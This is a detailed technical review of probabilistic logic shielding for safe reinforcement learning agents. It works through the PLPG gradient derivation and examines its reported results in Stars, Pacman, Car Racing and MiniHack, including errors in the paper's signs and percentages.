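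The Bayesian reading of the formula helps explain why reweighting alone offers little protection against a confident mistake. A strong prior outweighs moderate evidence, which is sensible when the prior is a belief about the thing in question, but here it is a preference the network has learned from rewards. A network that gives moving right a 99% probability may have learned only that the goal is usually on the right, which is no evidence about lava. The formula gives that preference the same weight as knowledge about the hazard. Training also adds a separate safety term that pushes the base policy away from risky actions.

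### Safeties of exactly 0 or 1

If every action safety is exactly 0 or 1, the policy safety is the total base probability of the safe actions. The formula gives each unsafe action a probability of 0 and keeps the probabilities of the safe actions in their original proportions. An agent gets the same distribution by redrawing until a rejection-based shield accepts its action. Yang and colleagues therefore treat rejection-based shields as a special case of probabilistic ones, although VSRL replaces rejected actions uniformly at random and so gives the permitted actions different probabilities than the formula does.

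The gain formula gives the same result, because a variable that is 1 with probability $m$ and otherwise 0 has variance $m(1-m)$. Dividing by $m$ gives a gain of $1 - m$, which raises the policy safety from $m$ to 1. The confident policy is no longer a problem either, since even a base probability of 0.99 becomes 0 when the action safety is 0.

This special case matters in practice because the sensors in Debot and colleagues' MiniHack games are perfect. The readings of 0.1 and 0.9 only illustrate the formula. In Cliff, the agent also always moves where it intends to, so the shield is hard and forbids any step into lava.

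Perfect sensors do not have this effect in Lava Lake, where the floor is slippery. If the only lava is directly above the agent, moving up has a safety of 0.1, because the agent slips sideways one time in ten. Moving left or right has a safety of 0.95, and moving down has a safety of 1. With equal base probabilities, the shielded agent still tries to move up with probability $0.1/3 \approx 0.03$.

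Only a safety of exactly 0 rules an action out. Chatterji and Acar show that a shield can therefore make an agent deterministic: if it gives all actions but one a safety of 0, the agent always takes the remaining one. According to the formula, any safety above 0 is enough for the remaining action, even 0.001, as long as the base policy gives that action some probability.

### When every action is unsafe

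The formula is undefined if every action the policy might take has a safety of 0, because the shield would then have to divide by a policy safety of 0. This would happen if the agent had to move and was certain to be surrounded by lava. It would also happen if the policy put all its probability on one forbidden action, even if safe alternatives existed.

Hard shields face the same difficulty. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the classical shield that normally keeps the policy's relative probabilities among the safe actions, but chooses uniformly among them if the policy gives them all zero probability. An action counts as safe if it minimizes the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the current state, so at least one action always qualifies, even when all of them are risky.

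Yang and colleagues' definition has no such rule. Their sensor networks make the problem unlikely, since a sigmoid output only reaches exactly 0 or 1 through numerical rounding. Some safety programs avoid it by always providing a safe action. In Stars, staying put has a safety of 1, and the program in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* defines stopping as safe. The policy safety then stays above 0 as long as the policy gives that action some probability.

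When the policy safety is close to zero, the formula is still defined, but the shielded policy doesn't show how dangerous the state is, because the action safeties affect it only through their ratios. If the three safeties in the lava example were 0.09, 0.01 and 0.1 instead of 0.9, 0.1 and 1, the agent would still go left, right and down with probabilities 0.25, 0.19 and 0.56, but its chance of surviving the step would be 8% instead of 80%. An engineer who wants the agent to stop or call for help in such a state would have to check the policy safety separately.

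## Training through the shield: the reward gradient and the safety gradient

During training, the agent acts with the shielded policy $\pi^+$, but training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the base policy $\pi$. Yang and colleagues' training rule, the *probabilistic logic policy gradient* (PLPG), treats the network and the shield as a single policy and adds a term that rewards safety.

### Learning from another policy's actions

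Agents behind a rejection-based shield usually learn with the ordinary policy gradient, although it assumes that they act with the policy they are updating. Yang and colleagues write this usual update as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta^+}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The agent draws its actions from $\pi^+$, but the update treats them as draws from $\pi$, which makes the method *off-policy*. Off-policy methods need the acting policy to give some probability to every action that the updated policy might take, and a hard shield sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero.

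This can lead to a poor policy even with perfect safety information, as in a small example that follows from the formula but is not in the paper. Suppose there is certainly lava on the right, so a hard shield forbids moving right. Each episode lasts one step, with a return of −1 for moving left and −2 for moving down. The last two columns give the average change in each action's score before softmax, under the usual update and under one that uses $\log \pi^+$ instead.

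| Action | Return | Base probability | Shielded probability | Change with $\log \pi$ | Change with $\log \pi^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Right | never taken | 0.7 | 0 | +1.17 | 0 |
| Down | −2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −1.00 | −0.22 |

The usual update makes moving right more likely, even though the agent has never done it. Every action the agent took had a negative return, so the update makes those actions less likely and shifts their probability to the forbidden one. As training continues, the base policy puts nearly all its probability on moving right. The shielded policy then settles at two thirds left and one third down, because at those probabilities the update lowers both scores equally fast. The agent's average return stays at −1.33, when it could be −1.

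This failure depends on using raw returns. If the update first subtracts the average return of −1.67, the two versions agree exactly, because the terms in which they differ average to zero. PPO similarly subtracts a learned estimate of each state's average return. But this estimate is poor early in training. PPO also limits its updates by comparing an action's new and old probabilities, which differ between the base and shielded policies. The mismatch can therefore still affect PPO, but probably much less than in this example.

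Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) observe a related problem in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*. Their shield hands control to a backup policy when it predicts danger. When the main policy was trained without safety information, returns varied widely between runs. They suspect that the main policy kept steering through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so the agent got neither through the hazard nor around it.

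### Putting the shielded policy into the gradient

The first half of PLPG removes the mismatch by replacing $\pi$ with $\pi^+$ throughout the formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta^+}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta^+(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Yang and colleagues call this the *shielded policy gradient*. To compute it, take the logarithm of the reweighting formula:

$$\log \pi_\theta^+(a \mid s) = \log P(\text{safe} \mid s,a) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log P_{\pi_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

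The action safety comes from the rules and the frozen sensor networks, so it does not depend on $\theta$ and its gradient is zero. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta^+(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

The last term accounts for the shield. Policy safety depends on the probabilities of all the actions, and ProbLog's compiled circuit supplies its derivative.

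With a softmax output, the ordinary gradient on an action's raw score is 1 minus its base probability if the agent took that action, and the negative of that probability otherwise. The shielded gradient uses the shielded probabilities instead. In the earlier lava example with uncertain sensors, the base policy moves left, right and down with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and shielding changes these to 0.25, 0.19 and 0.56. If the agent moves down and $\Psi_t$ is 1, the ordinary gradient is −0.1 for left, −0.7 for right and +0.8 for down, while the shielded gradient is −0.25, −0.19 and +0.44.

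Yang and colleagues argue that rejection-based shields cannot use this gradient because they are not differentiable. This is true of a shield that only accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. But if the shield can check every action, the reweighting formula works with safety values of 0 and 1, and its result is differentiable in $\theta$ as long as the policy gives some safe action a positive probability. For a game with five actions, an engineer could therefore fix the mismatch without probabilistic logic.

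### The safety term and its sign

The shielded policy gradient still rewards risky actions that pay off. If the agent moves right, happens to find no lava and reaches the goal, the update makes moving right more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the *semantic loss*, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training networks to satisfy logical constraints. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network's output satisfies the constraint. Here the constraint is `safe`, and the probability is the safety of the shielded policy:

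$$L(s) = -\log P_{\pi_\theta^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

The loss is 0 for a completely safe policy and grows without limit as policy safety approaches 0. In the lava example, the shielded policy has a safety of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22. At a safety of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6.

Training should raise the return and lower the loss, so gradient ascent has to subtract the gradient of $L$, weighted by a safety coefficient $\alpha$. Because $L$ already contains a minus sign, the term becomes positive:

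$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta^+}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta^+(a_t \mid s_t) + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta^+}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Venturato writes the rule this way, but Yang and colleagues put a minus sign before $\alpha$. Their safety gradient is correct on its own as the gradient of a loss to minimize, but they add it unchanged to the gradient of an objective they want to maximize.

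The lava example confirms that the sign should be plus. The gradient of $\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe})$ is +0.03 for moving left, −0.17 for moving right and +0.14 for moving down, so subtracting it would steer the agent into the lava. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since moderate values of $\alpha$ reduced violations in most of the games, sometimes greatly.

These gradients also show what Yang and colleagues mean by learning from unsafe actions. The program computes the safety of every action at once, so the agent can learn to avoid moving right without trying it. A rejection-based shield doesn't give the agent this information unless the designer adds a penalty.

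The safety term measures only how safe the agent's choice of action is in each state it visits. It does not penalize the earlier decision to enter a state where every action is dangerous. If all the actions in a state are equally risky, the loss is high but its gradient is zero, because changing the action probabilities would not improve the estimated safety. The agent can learn to avoid such states only through the reward.

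### What the shield hides from the base policy

Venturato's thesis argues that the safety term is also needed to correct a side effect of shielding. Putting the decomposition of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta$ into the shielded policy gradient gives, at each step,

$$\Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)$$

The subtracted part comes from renormalization, and it lowers the safety of the base policy when $\Psi_t$ is positive. An update can make a rewarded action more likely after shielding by moving base probability from safe alternatives to dangerous actions, because the shield removes most of the dangerous actions' probability. The base policy can therefore become more dangerous without the agent facing the full consequences.

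In the lava example with $\Psi_t = 1$, the renormalization part raises the raw score for moving right by 0.51, whichever action the agent took. The safety term lowers it by $0.17\alpha$, so the two cancel when $\alpha$ is about 3. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would also multiply the renormalization part by 100, and $\alpha$ would then have to be about 300. Venturato concludes that $\alpha$ should be proportional to the scale of the rewards. If it is too small, the reward outweighs the safety term, and if it is too large, the agent neglects its task.

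The argument is less straightforward when both parts of the gradient are combined. If every action had a return of 1, the ordinary part would lower the score for moving right by 0.51 on average, exactly cancelling the renormalization part. The combined effect depends on how an action's return compares with the average, so a positive return alone doesn't push the policy towards danger.

The base policy can still drift that way. In the table above, the update with $\log \pi^+$ leaves the score for moving right unchanged, raises the score for moving left and lowers the score for moving down. Moving down starts with a higher probability than moving left, so it loses more probability than moving left gains, and the difference goes to moving right. The agent never enters the lava while the shield is on, but its base policy has become slightly more dangerous, so an engineer cannot assume the shield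 is safe to remove after training.

The safety term does not prevent this drift when the shield is certain. It measures the safety of the *shielded* policy, which is already 1, so its gradient is zero. A term based on the safety of the *base* policy would still discourage the forbidden action.

The advice about scaling also depends on the software. Stable Baselines, the library that Yang and colleagues used for PPO, by default rescales its estimates of $\Psi_t$ to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so multiplying all the rewards by 100 has little effect on the balance with $\alpha$. Their chosen coefficients fit this explanation. With noisy sensors, they chose $\alpha = 1$ for the first versions of both Stars and Car Racing, even though they normalize returns on a scale up to 45 in Stars and up to 900 in Car Racing.

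### When training converges

Yang and colleagues' second proposition is that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if the agent has perfect safety information in all states. The shielded policy then has a safety of 1, so the safety term disappears. The remaining gradient has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, with $\pi^+$ in place of $\pi$, so Yang and colleagues apply Richard Sutton and colleagues' policy gradient theorem (2000).

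This argument works only if "perfect" means that every action is known to be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and that each state offers a safe action. A correct estimate of 0.95 on a slippery floor does not qualify, because the safety term then remains and opposes the reward. Sensor networks with 99% accuracy do not qualify either. The proposition therefore covers the case in which a hard shield would also have all the information it needs, but not the uncertain cases the method was designed for.

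The theorem gives a formula for the gradient of the expected return. With suitable step sizes and other technical conditions, following that gradient leads to a point where it is zero. For a neural network, that point may be only a local optimum, so the claim of convergence to "an optimal policy" needs further assumptions. The experiments used PPO with a fixed learning rate and clipped updates, and the theorem does not directly apply to that setup. Goodall and Belardinelli, who adapted PLPG as a penalty for continuous control, write that the convergence properties of their version need more work.

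The paper's stated goal also changed between versions. In the preprint, the goal is to find the best policy among those with a safety of 1 in every state or, if no optimal policy exists among them, a policy that is as safe as possible. In the conference version, the goal is to maximize a weighted sum of policy safety and return, so the agent can accept some risk for enough reward.

The Leuven group's more recent work does not always include the safety term. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* uses the shielded policy in PPO, and its table of PPO settings has no safety coefficient. Its sensors are noise-free and its rules contain no probabilities, so the term would be zero for single actions anyway.

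### Training with only one of the gradients

Yang and colleagues tested the two parts of PLPG separately in Stars, Car Racing and Pacman, a variant of Stars in which the fires move. Each game has an easier and a harder version. They trained every agent for 600,000 steps and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the average return over the last 100 episodes and then the total violations since the start of training, both normalized for each game.

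| Game | Noisy sensors: safety gradient only | Noisy: policy gradient only | Noisy: both | Perfect sensors: safety gradient only | Perfect: policy gradient only | Perfect: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.61 / 0.47 | 0.95 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.01 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.00 |
| Stars 2 | 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.42 |
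| Pacman 1 | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.39 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.86 / 0.25 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.18 | 1.00 / 0.14 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.21 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.74 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.20 | 0.76 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.17 |

"Policy gradient only" means the shielded policy gradient with $\alpha = 0$. "Safety gradient only" probably means the safety loss combined with an ordinary, unshielded policy gradient. This agent had the highest return in Car Racing 1, and an agent that learned nothing from rewards would have no reason to drive a lap.

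The clearest result in favour of using both gradients comes from Stars 1 with noisy sensors. On the paper's scale of 15,000 violations, the agent walked into fire about 4,350 times with the policy gradient alone and about 150 times with both. Adding the safety gradient also lowered its return from 0.95 to 0.74. In Stars 2 and Car Racing 2, the safety gradient reduced violations by more than 40% without lowering the return. It made no useful difference to violations in Pacman.

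Averaged over the six noisy configurations in the table, the violation score is 0.33 with both gradients, 0.49 with the policy gradient alone and 0.55 with the safety gradient alone. Using both gradients therefore lowers the score by 34% compared with the policy gradient alone and by 41% compared with the safety gradient alone. Yang and colleagues report smaller reductions of 15.5% and 25.5%.

In Car Racing 1 with perfect sensors, the safety gradient alone did better than the safety and reward gradients together, with a return of 1.00 against 0.62 and a violation score of 0.14 against 0.21. Yang and colleagues attribute the safety gradient's effectiveness in Car Racing to the car's inertia. The shield's rules ignore speed, and an agent trained without the shield can learn when those rules are wrong.

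The results with perfect sensors do not fit the printed formula well. In Stars and Car Racing, perfect sensors give every action a safety of 0 or 1, and the programs always leave at least one safe action. The shielded policy then has a safety of 1, so the safety term should have no effect, as the argument for the convergence proposition also assumes. Training with the policy gradient alone should therefore be the same as training with both gradients. The two agents' violation scores agree in Stars 1 but are 0.58 and 0.21 in Car Racing 1.

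One explanation is chance variation between groups of five runs, in which case many smaller differences in the table mean little. Another is that the software applied the safety loss to the base policy, whose safety can be below 1 even with perfect sensors. The experiments would then have tested a somewhat different rule from the one in the paper.

### Choosing the safety coefficient

Yang and colleagues also trained agents with five values of $\alpha$, using noisy sensors. The entries again give return and violations.

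| $\alpha$ | Stars 1 | Stars 2 | Pacman 1 | Pacman 2 | Car Racing 1 | Car Racing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 / 0.29 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.82 / 0.19 | 0.74 / 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.74 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.43 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.34 |
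| 5 | 0.17 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.77 | 0.27 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.77 |

A small coefficient on the safety term was often enough. In Car Racing 1, $\alpha = 0.1$ more than halved the violations and slightly raised the return. Increasing it to 1 reduced the violation score by only another 0.01 and lowered the return from 0.99 to 0.83. In Pacman, violations were lowest with no safety term, though only by 0.01.

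Yang and colleagues chose the coefficient for each game by comparing violations in these same runs, and the "both" results for noisy sensors in the previous table come from the chosen runs. This selection makes PLPG look somewhat better, but it cannot explain the drop in Stars 1, where all three coefficient values from 0.1 to 1 gave a violation score of 0.01.

At $\alpha = 5$, the return was the lowest of any value tested in every game, and in five of the six games the agent also had more violations than with no safety term. Venturato's warning about overly large coefficients explains the low returns but not the extra violations. An agent trained only for estimated safety could stand still in Stars and never touch a fire, yet this one touched fires about 7,500 times in Stars 1. The large coefficient may have destabilized training. PPO's clipping limits how strongly the reward part can move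 the policy, but it doesn't limit the safety loss's effect if that loss sits outside the clipped objective.

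## Measured results in games: Stars, Pacman, Car Racing and MiniHack

The main evidence for PLPG is a comparison with three other agents. Yang and colleagues used the same games as in the gradient tests, again with 600,000 training steps and five random seeds. The four agents were:

- PPO, which has no shield and no safety sensors.
- VSRL, which has a rejection-based shield.
- ε-VSRL, a variant that accepts any action with a small probability ε, whatever the shield's verdict. Yang and colleagues invented it to see whether a bit of distrust in the sensors helps.
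- PLPG, which has the probabilistic logic shield and both gradients.

The agent called VSRL is simpler than the system that Hunt and colleagues built. It applies PLPG's rules to rounded readings from PLPG's sensors, rather than using an object detector and a formally derived monitor, and it resamples actions from its policy until the shield accepts one. This keeps the comparison fair, but the results give little indication of how the full system would have performed.

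### Games and scores

In Stars and Pacman, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, earns 1 point per star, and earns 10 more for collecting the last one. The episode ends without a bonus if the agent touches a fire or reaches 200 steps. Dying carries no penalty beyond the lost chance to collect more. Without the bonus, an agent that needs more than ten steps for each remaining star would score higher by walking into a fire than by continuing. In Car Racing, the agent earns small rewards for following the track. It loses 100 points for driving off the map but none for driving on the grass, which is what counts as a violation.

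The harder versions of the games give Stars slippery movement, Pacman two ghosts instead of one, and Car Racing a curvier track. Yang and colleagues used the same map for every episode within each configuration, so the agents never faced a new layout.

As in the gradient tests, the scores are average return over the last 100 episodes and total violations during training, each divided by a fixed maximum. For violations, that maximum is 7,000 in Pacman 1 and 15,000 in Stars 1 and Pacman 2. The preprint gives 15 for Stars 2, presumably a misprint for 15,000. In Car Racing the range is 0 to 1, so the score must be some kind of rate, but the paper doesn't define it.

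These scores don't directly show how often the agents die. PPO's score of 0.90 in Stars 1 means about 13,500 deaths by fire in 600,000 steps, or one every 44 steps.

These are the violation scores. The means in the last row follow from the other rows.

| Game | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy | PLPG, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
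| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The same agents had these returns:

| Game | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy | PLPG, noisy |
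|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Stars 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

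PLPG has the lowest mean violation score with either kind of sensor, without reducing its average return. With noisy sensors, it has the lowest or joint lowest violations in five of the six configurations and the highest return in three. Yang's AIhub article calls it "the safest and most rewarding among all agents", which is true of the averages but not of every game.

### Where the gain comes from

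PLPG commits fewer violations than VSRL, and the two Car Racing configurations account for about 80% of the total gap with perfect sensors and 72% with noisy ones. This is partly because VSRL does badly in Car Racing. With perfect sensors, it leaves the track more often than PPO, which has no shield, because the shield's rules ignore the car's speed.

In the four grid-world configurations, having a shield matters much more than which kind it is. The mean violation score is 0.88 for PPO and, with noisy sensors, 0.50 for VSRL and 0.40 for PLPG. In Stars 1, rejection alone prevents nearly all violations, and PLPG's benefit is a higher return.

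The gain in Pacman is small. In Pacman 2 with perfect sensors, ghosts caught the PLPG agent about 8,700 times (a score of 0.58) and the VSRL agent about 9,300 times (0.62), compared with 12,300 times for PPO. The PLPG agent still died about once every 69 steps, so it was far from safe even with a shield.

One reason may be that the printed safety program for Pacman counts all five actions as unsafe when a ghost is next to the agent, so it does not distinguish good escapes from bad ones. The program looks two steps ahead and assumes that the agent stays still on the second step, while a ghost may move to any neighbouring cell on both. An adjacent ghost can therefore reach every cell that the agent could have moved to. The agent can get into this position without warning because its sensors cover only two cells in each direction. It can step towards a ghost three cells away while the ghost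 steps towards it.

Rounding noisy sensor readings did no visible harm to VSRL's safety, as its mean violation score is 0.58 with perfect sensors and 0.55 with rounded noisy ones. PLPG's lead over VSRL is also about the same, 0.24 with perfect sensors and 0.23 with noisy ones. Both results are awkward for the method's original motivation, because Yang and colleagues write that rounding sensor readings is harmful for safety even when the sensors are over 99% accurate.

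With perfect sensors in Stars and Car Racing, both shields turn a given base policy into the same shielded policy, so PLPG's lead there must come from its training method or from chance. The noisy sensors were probably too accurate to properly test how the shields handle uncertainty, because networks that accurate produce few readings in the middle of the range.

### The headline percentages

Yang and colleagues summarize their results in percentages, such as 24.5% lower violation than VSRL with noisy sensors. A reader would normally take this as a relative reduction, but their table gives a relative reduction of 41% and a difference of 22.7 percentage points on the normalized scale.

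| PLPG compared with | Reported | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations: PPO, perfect sensors | 50.2% lower | 44.2 | 57% |
| Violations: VSRL, perfect | 25.7% lower | 23.7 | 41% |
| Violations: PPO, noisy sensors | 51.3% lower | 45.5 | 58% |
| Violations: VSRL, noisy | 24.5% lower | 22.7 | 41% |
| Violations: ε-VSRL, noisy | 13.5% lower | 13.2 | 29% |
| Return: PPO, perfect | 0.5% higher | 0.5 | 0.8% |
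| Return: VSRL, perfect | 4.8% higher | 4.8 | 8.1% |
| Return: PPO, noisy | 4.5% higher | 4.5 | 7.0% |
| Return: VSRL, noisy | 6.5% higher | 6.5 | 10.5% |
| Return: ε-VSRL, noisy | 6.7% higher | 2.7 | 4.1% |

Four of the five figures for return exactly match the differences in points, so those four are not relative changes. The fifth, 6.7%, could be a mistake for 2.7%.

The figures for violations are all closer to the differences in points, but none matches exactly. A passage about Car Racing makes it more likely that they are differences in points. It reports that ε-VSRL reduces violations by 37.8% compared with PPO, and PLPG by 50.2%. The figure for PLPG is identical to the average over all six configurations. The figure for ε-VSRL equals 51.3 (the gap between PPO and PLPG) minus 13.5 (the gap between ε-VSRL and PLPG), a subtraction that makes sense only for points on a common scale. Both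 figures therefore seem to describe all the games, although the passage presents them as results for Car Racing. For Car Racing alone, the table gives relative reductions of 20% for ε-VSRL with noisy sensors and 67% for PLPG with perfect ones.

According to the same passage, VSRL causes 18% more violations than PPO in Car Racing. The 18% is again the exact difference in points, and the relative increase is 31%. The percentages for the gradient tests, 15.5% and 25.5%, are also close to the differences in points, which are 16.5 and 22.3.

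The conference version repeats all these percentages and adds that they are averages over the six configurations. It refers readers to an appendix for the detailed numbers, but the appendix printed with it contains only the experimental settings. Only the preprint has a table of results for each configuration, but Yang and colleagues put the data behind their plots on GitHub.

The remaining mismatch of up to six points in the violation figures has no obvious explanation, though the text and the table may come from different batches of runs. The mistake will lead readers who take the violation percentages as relative reductions to underestimate PLPG's advantage.

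### Tuning and chance

Yang and colleagues chose ε, like α, by taking the value that gave the fewest violations in each configuration. Plain VSRL has nothing to tune, so its single attempt is being compared with the best of several for PLPG.

Judging from the preprint's data for noisy sensors, setting α to 0.1 in every game would have raised PLPG's mean violation score from 0.33 to 0.35, still far below VSRL's 0.55. Its mean return would have improved from 0.68 to 0.74. So the choice of α does not explain PLPG's lead, and a designer could apparently have used one value for all the games.

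The outcome for ε-VSRL is quite different. These are its violation scores for each value of ε, where 0 is plain VSRL and 1 is PPO:

| Game | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Stars 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
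| Pacman 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

No single value of ε gives a lower mean than plain VSRL. ε-VSRL reaches its mean of 0.46 in the main comparison only because the best ε was chosen for each game. In both Car Racing configurations that value was 0.5, which lets half of the proposed actions through unchecked.

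The table also shows roughly how much the scores vary by chance. In Stars 1 they rise steadily with ε, as expected. In Car Racing 2, as ε rises from 0.05 to 0.5, they go from 0.86 to 0.57 to 0.95 to 0.45. It is hard to think of a real effect that would produce this pattern, so averages of five runs in this game probably differ by 0.2 or more by chance alone. In Pacman 1, neighbouring values differ by up to 0.21.

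PLPG's lead in Car Racing remains despite this. Its violation scores there range from 0.17 to 0.34 for α between 0.1 and 1, and no agent in the table above scores below 0.45. Its lead of 0.07 in Pacman 1 is well within the noise. In Pacman 2, PLPG scores between 0.58 and 0.62 for every α up to 1, while VSRL scores between 0.62 and 0.68 for every ε up to 0.1. A small real advantage for PLPG is therefore plausible in Pacman 2.

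### MiniHack: shields against penalties

None of the 2023 agents learned from a penalty for unsafe actions, although a penalty is an obvious, simpler alternative to a shield. Debot and colleagues compared the two in MiniHack in 2025. They published the software and an interactive website, and the work won the Best Technical Demonstration Award at AAAI that year, according to the project page, *NeSy MiniHack*.

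Their games include Key Room, Monster Room and Lava Lake, whose safety programs appear above, and Cliff, in which the agent walks along the edge of a field of lava. Cliff is based on a well-known textbook example. The goal in all four games is a staircase.

The demonstration paper contains no measurements, but Venturato's thesis reports them. Both agents use PPO with the same network sizes. Each step carries a small penalty, and dying carries a penalty of 1 point in Cliff and 0.5 points in Monster Room and Lava Lake. The table shows how many training steps each agent took to reach the best policy.

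| Game | Agent with penalties only | Shielded agent | Deaths of the shielded agent during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 500,000 | 10,000 | none |
| Monster Room | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Key Room | 600,000 | 200,000 | impossible in this game |
| Lava Lake | more than 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 to 100 times fewer than without a shield |

These differences are much larger than those in the 2023 games. The conditions were also close to ideal, with perfect sensors and rules that described the games correctly, down to the exact slip probabilities in Lava Lake. Venturato ran each experiment that measured deaths with three random seeds. For Lava Lake he skipped two seeds whose maps had no viable safe path to the goal, so a safe solution always existed.

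Safety explains only part of the faster learning. PPO collected 2,048 steps between updates here, so the shielded agent in Cliff needed only about five rounds of updates. Besides keeping the agent safe, its shield forbids walking into walls, which is harmless but wastes time. Together, the two rules remove a large share of the possible mistakes in such a simple game. In Key Room, where nothing is dangerous, the threefold speed-up comes from the shield's hints about the key and the door, which an agent trained only with penalties doesn't get.

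Lava Lake is the most informative of the four games because its slippery floor makes safety a matter of degree. Venturato used a safety coefficient of 30 there and 0.1 in the other games. All four games have rewards of similar size, so reward scale cannot explain the difference. In Cliff and Monster Room, though, the shield is certain about every action, so the safety term is zero whenever a safe action exists and its coefficient has little effect. The thesis does not report results for Lava Lake with other coefficients.

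### Changing the game after training

Debot and colleagues also claim that after training, a user can add more lava or monsters to a game, or replace the shield's rules, and "still guarantee the safety of the agent". They argue that this is possible because the shield takes new sensor readings at every step, and its rules refer to lava in general rather than to specific lava tiles on the training map.

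Venturato illustrates this with one example from Cliff. After training, he placed extra lava on the path both agents had learned. The shielded agent went around it, and the unshielded agent walked into it. On the website, visitors can make such changes themselves or add a shield to an agent that trained without one. There are no figures for how often the shielded agent survives such changes or still reaches the goal.

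The claim is convincing for extra lava in Cliff, where the sensors are perfect and moves never slip. The shield keeps the agent out of the new lava as long as there is a safe move that the agent's policy does not rule out. The word "guarantee" is too strong for the other changes. Several monsters can leave an agent with no safe move, and in Lava Lake the shielded agent sometimes dies even without any changes. A changed shield also protects only against the dangers its new rules describe, so a new kind of danger would need its own sensor and rule.

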